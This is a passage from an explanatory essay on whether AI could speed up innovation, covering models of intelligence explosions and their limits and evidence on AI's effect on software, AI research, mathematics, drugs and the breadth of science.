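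They then account for equipment and physical labour by giving thought a 70% weight in research and physical inputs a 30% weight. With physical inputs fixed, growth could still start at ten times its usual rate if thought increased by a further factor of about 3.7. To be cautious, they raise the total increase required over the decade to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the increase they forecast.

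This calculation assumes that σ is 1, so enough thought can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If σ were 0.5, with the same weights, even unlimited thought would raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and the enormous margin in their forecast would make no difference. After their allowance for duplicated work, growth would rise from 1.25% to about 3% a year, then fade unless physical inputs also increased.

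MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider experiments that researchers must run one after another. In a footnote, they try a model in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then gives growth of about 20% a year, only slightly above the rate needed for the tenfold acceleration they are looking for. They concede that their case is then no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

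Their main reply to the objection is that abundant thought would change which experiments people run. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment and analysing its results. They could also reuse old data, or replace some experiments with simulations in fields such as materials science and the study of how drugs move through the body.

Simulations are most useful where researchers have already collected enough data to make them accurate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and researchers still need experiments to study some properties that matter for drugs.

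More people and machines could also run experiments. At first, AI scientists might direct people who had moved from other jobs, and robots might take over later. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, though improving rapidly. If mass production lowered the price of robots as quickly as it did for solar panels, making 100,000 times as many robots would cut their price by about 97.5%. But advanced factories usually take one to three years to build, so robots would probably relieve the shortage of experimenters only after a delay.

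MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in computer science and mathematics could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. That is reasonable if progress means new knowledge of any kind, but less convincing if it means higher living standards, because new theorems don't make up for a missing cancer treatment.

### Mathematics and drug trials

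Mathematics needs almost no materials, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. If thinking takes 99% of the time, making it instantaneous speeds up research a hundredfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI systems spending the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that people discovered five years ago. Mathematicians would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving, and engineers would need time to apply the useful ones.

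Faster thinking alone would speed up drug development much less. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test on people. If design were instantaneous, testing would still take seven years, so development would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Administrative delays add to the wait. After Pfizer and BioNTech announced the results of the final trial of their COVID vaccine, almost a month passed before a key meeting about its emergency approval in the US. One possible reason was a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

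Intelligence could still increase the number of successful drugs. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long. Current AI seems to help more narrowly. Research cited by Bazzichi and colleagues found that it speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in companies that know the field well enough to reject its false leads.

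Long trials also delay progress, but they don't necessarily slow it permanently. If companies start ten times as many seven-year trials each year, patients wait seven years for the first of the extra results, but after that ten times as many results arrive each year. This works only if there are enough patients and the trials don't depend on one another. If each trial has to build on the results of the last, researchers can complete only one seven-year trial in a decade, however intelligent they are.

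A drug to slow ageing would be an extreme case, because researchers would have to follow people for decades or find an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts how long they will stay healthy. A more intelligent researcher might find a promising sign in existing data within days, but it would take at least one long trial to confirm that a drug that improves this sign also lengthens healthy life.

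## How would an acceleration end?

Even if machines removed every bottleneck in research, growth couldn't keep speeding up forever. Each improvement takes some minimum time to make, which by itself would leave growth fast but steady. The laws of physics also limit how good many technologies can get, and a maximum level of technology would eventually stop growth.

### Acceleration without infinity

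In the model of AI software used earlier, the yearly gain is proportional to some power of the level of technology, A. If that power is above 1, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite by a fixed date. Ord points out that acceleration doesn't always lead to infinity. Suppose instead that:

yearly gain in A = k × A × log A

The growth rate is then k × log A, which rises as technology improves. If A takes ten years to go from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 ten years later and 100 million ten years after that. The growth rate doubles every decade, but A is finite at every date.

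Ord suggests that the A log A case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more useful as the total grows, because they learn from one another's work. Each researcher's contribution might then be proportional to log A. He admits that this is a narrow case, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily cancel this weak advantage.

### Improvement in rounds

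These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test an AI system before that system can help to build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the generation time is about a tenth of a second, so people often don't notice that the volume rises in steps. A round of AI improvement can take months.

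Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite at a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and their total gain is infinite. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are.

For example, suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. The total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, all the rounds together take about 100 years. A then becomes infinite by the end of that time, even if round n adds only 1/n of a unit.

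But after ten years, A would have gained only about ten units on the path that leads to infinity, while on the other path it would be too large to write out in digits. Whether growth would eventually become infinite is therefore a poor guide to its speed in any period people care about.

### A minimum time for each round

Ord traces the speed explosion to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's version, as in Chalmers's, computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, becoming infinite after four years.

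Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a somewhat different model, whose result also depended on spending. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once AI had doubled the size of the computer science community. The model reached infinity after about 4.6 years if a year's spending could buy, at the initial prices, enough machines to match all the human computer scientists. With a hundredth of that spending, it took about 21.5 years. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, noting that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid.

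The following table shows an illustrative calculation based on Ord's version of the model, with the added assumption that each doubling takes at least three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading AI model.

| Doubling | Completed without a minimum | Completed with a three-month minimum | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Year 2 | Year 2 | 2 times |
| Second | Year 3 | Year 3 | 4 times |
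| Third | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 | 8 times |
| Fourth | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 | 16 times |
| Fifth | Year 3.88 | Year 4 | 32 times |
| Sixth | Year 3.94 | Year 4.25 | 64 times |
| Ninth | Year 3.99 | Year 5 | 512 times |

With the minimum, computers are 32 times as fast by year 4, and their speed then increases 16-fold every year. This exponential growth is extremely fast, but its rate is constant. The two paths are identical until year 3.75, so until then nobody could tell from computer speed alone which one they were on.

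Ord thinks each round of improvement is likely to have some minimum time. An AI system can improve the software tools around it within seconds, but he expects such quick gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades. Once rounds reach their minimum time, A grows exponentially if each round improves it by the same percentage, but its percentage growth rate falls if each round adds the same amount.

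Three months may not be the minimum, because a company with more efficient algorithms could use them to train its next model faster instead of making it more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, simulated how much the need for training would slow a software explosion. The explosion took about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasted 30 days. Except with very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasted more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

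Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that progress will eventually be about 100 times as fast as in recent years, with effective computing power doubling roughly every day. They point out that engineers can test some improvements to a trained model in a day, and that the number of fruit flies, and so of fruit fly brains, can double within days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so the speed at which flies multiply is weak evidence about how quickly factories could produce computer chips.

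### A ceiling on technology

Now suppose that technology can't rise above some maximum level, K. Another illustrative equation combines this ceiling with a yearly gain that would otherwise be proportional to A²:

yearly gain in A = k × A² × (1 − A ÷ K)

growth rate of A = k × A × (1 − A ÷ K)

While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth accelerates almost as if there were no ceiling. The growth rate rises until A reaches half of K, then falls towards zero. In the table, A starts at 1, K is 100 and k is 0.01. Without the ceiling, A would become infinite in year 100.

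| Year | Level of technology | Growth rate | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 92.4 | 10 | 9.0% | 0.9 |
| 99.5 | 25 | 18.8% | 4.7 |
| 102.6 | 50 | 25.0% | 12.5 |
| 103.8 | 67 | 22.2% | 14.8 |
| 105.7 | 90 | 9.0% | 8.1 |
| 108.2 | 99 | 1.0% | 1.0 |

Technology takes 92 years to rise from 1 to 10, then only 16 more to almost reach the ceiling. Between levels 50 and 67, the growth rate falls even though the yearly gain still rises.

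A higher ceiling would make growth peak at a higher rate and earlier. If K were 1,000 instead of 100, the growth rate would peak at 250%, about two years sooner, because the ceiling would hold growth back less on the way up. Doubling k would halve every date in the table, so growth would start to slow in year 51.

A faster rise would also bring AI software to its limits sooner. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the software has room to improve a trillionfold, which is about 40 doublings. AI systems would use up that room in ten years at one doubling every three months, or in 40 days at one a day. Davidson and Houlden give a range from a millionfold to ten quadrillionfold. At one doubling a day, AI systems would reach the two ends of that range only about a month apart.

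Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would meet both kinds of limit. Growth would first continue at the pace of human research, then accelerate as machines shortened each round. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be fast but steady, then slow as technology approached its ceiling.

In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, however, Ord said that AI improving AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion at all. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because a tenfold speed-up without any further acceleration would still bring a decade of AI progress every year.

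### What could set the ceiling?

Physics sets a known limit for some technologies. Electric motors already convert around 90% of their electricity into motion, so better designs could get at most about 11% more work from the same electricity. Heat pumps have more room to improve. Across a temperature difference of 10°C, they could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four.

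Computer chips are much further from their limits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about 100 times better with current technology, and about a million times better before approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information. Computers that avoided erasing information might improve even further.

Rising costs could stop progress before physical limits do. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that rate, a factory would cost about 1,000 times as much after thirty years, and few companies could afford one even if they knew how to build it.

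Energy would eventually limit the number of chips. Davidson and colleagues think capturing all of the Sun's output would allow about a billion times as many chips as energy captured on Earth would. Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, it would be growing by only 0.3% a year.

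Ideas could also run out, but the fact that they get harder to find doesn't by itself create a ceiling. In the Jones model, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress but never stops. Ord points out that this follows from the equation Jones chose, and that progress does stop under other equations. Nobody knows which kind of equation is right for technology as a whole, and Huebner's ceiling came from the curve he fitted.

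AI could also stop improving well before it reached any of these limits. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than another kind of system running on the same hardware. AI might also lack the data to learn some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words. In a separate article, Forethought considers the objection that today's AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought doubts, however, that a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

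Most of these limits apply to a particular technology, and its replacement may have a higher limit, as jets did when they replaced propellers. A slowdown in one technology is therefore weak evidence that technology as a whole is near a limit.

### How could an observer tell?

The growth rate at a single moment doesn't show which phase a technology is in. In the example with a ceiling, growth is 9% both at level 10, when it is accelerating, and at level 90, when it is slowing down. A more useful measure is how much the growth rate rises each time technology doubles. Without a ceiling, it would double too. With the ceiling, it rises 1.83-fold between levels 8 and 16, 1.62-fold between levels 16 and 32, and hardly at all between levels 32 and 64. This gives only a little warning, because the growth rate peaks less than two years after technology reaches level 32. Real data are also noisy enough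 to hide the difference between 1.83 and 2.

World population is an example of an acceleration that ended. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1 divided by population against time, so that growth that would reach infinity at a fixed date appears as a straight line falling to zero. From about 1800, world population closely followed such a line, which would have reached zero in 2030. After 2000, the data moved clearly above it.

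The end of the acceleration was visible much earlier in the growth rate. For population to stay on a trend toward infinity in 2030, its growth rate would have had to rise from about 1.5% a year in 1965 to 3.3% in 2000. Instead, the rate peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Population kept rising, so anyone who looked only at the total could have missed the change for decades.

The end of an acceleration can be clear in the data long before anyone can estimate where growth will stop. Yakovenko forecast a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, but his own data gave 8.06 billion in 2023, so growth of just under 1% a year would take population past that peak by 2026. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), the latest United Nations projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

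An observer of AI would also have to choose the right measure. Suppose an AI system goes from one mistake in 10 tasks to one in 100, then one in 1,000, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises to infinity, while the success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizons behave somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. They could become infinite if AI completed every task of the kind METR tests, even if it still lacked other important abilities.

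Ord recommends measuring generation time directly and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it. If growth is accelerating mainly because the rounds are getting shorter, it should become steadier once they stop shortening, even if AI is still far from any ceiling. But a few rounds of data aren't enough to tell how far the acceleration will go. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, it would keep accelerating but never become infinite. Falling growth wouldn't prove that the acceleration is over either, because the slower chip loops could still take over from the software loop.

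## Are AI tools speeding up research now?

Many researchers use AI every day, so their work offers an early test of whether greater intelligence speeds up innovation. AI tools may help people finish single tasks faster, such as fixing a bug, or whole projects, such as developing a new program or drug. They may also make technology improve faster overall. A speedup at one of these levels doesn't guarantee a speedup at the next. A programmer who fixes bugs in half the time may wait just as long for a colleague to approve each fix, and a company that finishes twice as many programs may not produce any that people want.

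Most of the evidence comes from software, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record almost everything they do.

### Do individual tasks go faster?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment in which programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The 16 programmers had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, and outside experts had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

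The trial studied people who knew their code extremely well and used AI from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about beginners or newer tools. Its finding that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them remains more relevant, because much of the later evidence relies on such judgements.

METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The uncertainty range was 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

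The true gains were probably larger, because the people who relied most on AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

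Other methods probably exaggerate the gain. METR (2026) estimated that work seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on how much more productive they became. The research group Epoch AI points out about a similar estimate that engineers without AI would build less, or build something different, rather than produce the same work by hand.

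Suppose a researcher uses AI to make an interactive chart in one hour, when making it by hand would have taken ten. Without AI, she would have made a plain chart in an hour. AI made the interactive chart ten times faster to produce, but it saved her no time. The gain is how much more useful the interactive chart is than the plain one.

For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, instead of how much faster they worked. METR's *Featured Research* reports median answers between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, but warns that there are reasons to doubt figures this large. AI very likely speeds up many programming tasks now, but nobody has a reliable figure for the average speedup.

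### Do more projects get finished?

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its programmers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records for 802 programmers between January 2024 and April 2026.

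The average programmer's output rose 109%, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% to 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though both tend to underestimate a gain that grows with use. Output rose by only about 12% when people first adopted AI, and most of the increase came as they kept using it.

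The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. But the study did not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

The gain was about 44% in parts of the code started since 2022, but only 12% in older parts, and the 12% may be due to chance. This may help explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown, since its participants worked on large, mature projects.

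Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company had about three times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

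He and his colleagues think their results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and paid for unlimited use. Over nine months, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer, much faster than output.

AI research shows signs of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally became less common as signs of automation increased. However, the difference between AI-written and other changes disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them.

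Merged code is still not a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them:

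| Stage of production | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review, test and release what AI has written. The researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. If we use that elasticity in the earlier formula for thought and experiments, which gives the two inputs equal weight, even an unlimited supply of one input raises output by only 26%. The researchers' own model has several stages, so this figure only illustrates how tight such a limit can be.

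The figure for releases includes AI that completes code or works alongside a programmer, but not autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because the agents can't release software directly.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of new apps have almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study also doesn't cover software that organisations write for themselves, such as a laboratory's analysis code.

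The last rows of the table matter most for innovation. The number of lines of code written rose enormously, but people's use of new apps did not change. This suggests that further improvements in writing code would add little by themselves, and that AI would help more if it could judge what is worth building or test it reliably. There is fairly good evidence that programmers with AI finish more software, but the increase is much smaller than the gain in the tasks that AI does best.

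### Is AI itself improving faster?

If AI speeds up any field as a whole, AI research could well be the first. But the field is hard to study from outside, so most of the figures come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share of research and development.

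In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

These companies sell the products they are measuring. Even if the figures are accurate, the share of work that AI does doesn't measure the speed of research, because the remaining work can still hold research back.

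In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

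METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

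This probably counts as acceleration in the strict sense, because gaining more points a year means a higher percentage growth rate in algorithmic efficiency. But it could be a one-time jump, and Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 9% with 15% per point suggested that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called this estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI by itself has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon do more of the work alone.

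The result depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation is that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would make later growth look too fast. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

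Interconnects gave another reason for caution about test scores in 2025, which is that AI companies treat popular tests as goals and may pay millions of dollars for training data that closely resembles them. A score can therefore rise because companies directed their effort at that test. Interconnects also expected AI to help with research without obviously accelerating it. METR's findings are consistent with AI mostly assisting people, but they count against the prediction of no obvious acceleration. They also surprised some people who expected more from AI than Interconnects did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

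Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what drove the speedup could help other companies go faster, but he accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. METR's judgement is still better evidence than Anthropic's own, because METR took no payment from the company apart from free use of its models.

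The largest reported gains come from Anthropic's staff. Users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quick polls on the company's chat system. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The staff may be overestimating the gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But a twelvefold gain for individuals could also be compatible with a twofold gain for the company if experiments and decisions limit the company's overall progress.

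Cunningham and colleagues list the most helpful data that AI companies could feasibly publish: how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, computing power and data, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Independent tests of complete research projects are less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every step of a project without producing a finding that experts accept.

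There is therefore moderate evidence that AI is helping one AI company's models improve faster, at least on tasks with clear answers. It is much less clear that AI is speeding up progress in any other technology, and national productivity figures are not enough to tell.

### Mathematics, proteins and drugs

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even after a computer has checked a proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

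If 300 of the manuscripts each needed a month of checking, one expert would take 25 years to get through them. The number of manuscripts is strong evidence that AI can now produce large amounts of mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of that work is important. Its importance will depend partly on whether other mathematicians use it.

AI has had longer to affect protein research, because AlphaFold 2 has been predicting protein structures since 2020. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This suggests that predictions can encourage experiments as well as replace them. But the most active laboratories may also have been the most eager to adopt AlphaFold. A new structure is also several steps from a new treatment.

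*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with the usual rate of about 40–65%. About 40% succeeded in the second phase, which tests whether a drug appears to work. That is similar to the rate for other drugs, but only about ten AI-discovered drugs had got that far. One interpretation is that AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

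One of the most closely watched AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short, and larger trials will take years no matter how quickly AI found the molecule.

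### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, one paper seemed to provide much stronger evidence from laboratory science. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, described how a large American company introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. The company had supposedly given it to 1,018 scientists at randomly chosen times. Those with the tool were said to have discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product prototypes. The best scientists reportedly almost doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

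If the data had been sound, the paper would have linked faster tasks to more inventions and then to new products in one experiment. Newspapers covered it, other researchers cited it, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how the company had benefited from it. They couldn't resolve his doubts and took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. That May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive and from the journal considering it. It did not say what the review had found, citing student privacy.

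The paper spread widely before outsiders could examine its data or even identify the company. Its numbers were plausible and in places unsurprising, which probably made readers less likely to question them. MIT's decision means that nobody should use those figures to estimate how much AI speeds up laboratory research, including in growth models or forecasts that adopted them before May 2025. It doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

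## Could smarter research lower the rate of innovation?

Smarter research could slow innovation if it used up the available ideas, or if researchers later lost the gain in intelligence. But innovation might also slow while there was still plenty to discover and researchers were as able as ever. Better researchers might need fewer inventions to make the same progress. Their tools might lead them to the same few problems, or help them write more papers than anyone could check. Researchers might also decide that it was safer to go slowly.

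Some of these changes would hold technology back, while others would only lower the counts that people use to measure it.

### Fewer but better inventions

Suppose a company doubles the capacity of its batteries in ten years by releasing a slightly better version every year. Capacity then grows by about 7% a year. A smarter team might skip most of the intermediate designs and reach the same capacity in eight years with only two releases, one every four years. Capacity would grow faster, by about 9% a year, but innovation measured by the number of products released per year would fall by 75%.

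Better judgement would also help researchers avoid dead ends. At the usual success rate of about 10%, a company has to test about 100 drugs on people to get ten successes. If it could recognise half of the failures in advance, it would have to test only 55 to bring patients the same ten drugs. Bloom and colleagues counted clinical trials as research effort in one of their estimates, so by their method this would be a rise in research productivity. Anyone who measured innovation by the number of trials would see a decline.

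Patents could become rarer for a similar reason. Competing laboratories may patent slightly different solutions to the same problem, and a laboratory that could predict that it would come second might work on something else. With less duplication, laboratories could produce useful ideas faster even as the number of patents fell.

John Smart, who ran the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, thought a change of this kind was already under way. He told Adler in 2005 that he accepted Huebner's finding of a decline, but that innovation was becoming less visible as it passed from people to machines. He gave the example of car buyers, who see a new model but not the huge amount of computation that went into its design, supply chain and manufacture. Smart believed the real pace of change was increasing, and he expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080.

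Such unnoticed advances add up, though Huebner dismissed them as minor. A thousand improvements of 0.1% each would make a factory 2.7 times as productive, even if each were too small to be mentioned in a history of technology.

Productivity data are a better test of Smart's argument than lists of inventions. If computers improve how factories make cars, TFP should rise even if historians don't record the improvement. But American TFP growth has mostly been low since the 1970s. Hidden innovation could explain why lists of inventions show a decline, but it can't explain slow productivity growth unless the benefits are missing from economic statistics too.

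In a review of Huebner's article, Smart suggested another explanation, in which the decline would be real. As people get richer, technology meets more of their needs, so they may care less about improving it and more about personal growth. He compared this with population growth and energy use, which he thought also level off as incomes rise. People who already have good housing and transport might still want innovation in entertainment or social life, but such innovation is harder to count.

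The idea that people will run out of needs is speculative. Rich people still want treatments for cancer and dementia, and new products often create new wants. Smart also found that US patents per person had climbed back to 95% of their 1914 peak, which weakened the case that there was a decline to explain.

So far, AI has increased output. Programmers who use it write far more code and release somewhat more software, and researchers are posting papers at a record rate. Today's tools mostly make it easier to produce more of everything, though smarter research could still lead to fewer but better inventions. If the number of inventions did fall later, we would learn little from that without also measuring how much each one achieved.

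### When everyone searches in the same place

A research tool makes some questions easier to answer than others. If it works best on questions that already have plenty of data, scientists may move towards those questions even when the most important discoveries lie elsewhere.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

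Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others. AI may not have caused these differences, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but the study couldn't fully establish the cause.

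To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Data availability seemed to be a major reason, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference.

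Papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many scientists are working on the same popular topics without taking much notice of each other. If so, AI may increase duplicated research as well as output.

The narrowing is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the collection, although their share has been growing quickly. If AI allowed scientists to write many more papers, they could cover more topics in total even if each batch were slightly less varied.

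Most of the data also come from before the spread of large language models, which may have different effects. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), by Kusumegi and colleagues, found that scientists who adopted these models cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less famous papers. This is evidence that not every AI tool narrows research, although scientists can read more widely without choosing more unusual problems. AlphaFold2 also seems to have drawn scientists towards neglected proteins.

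### Why good data can prevent a discovery

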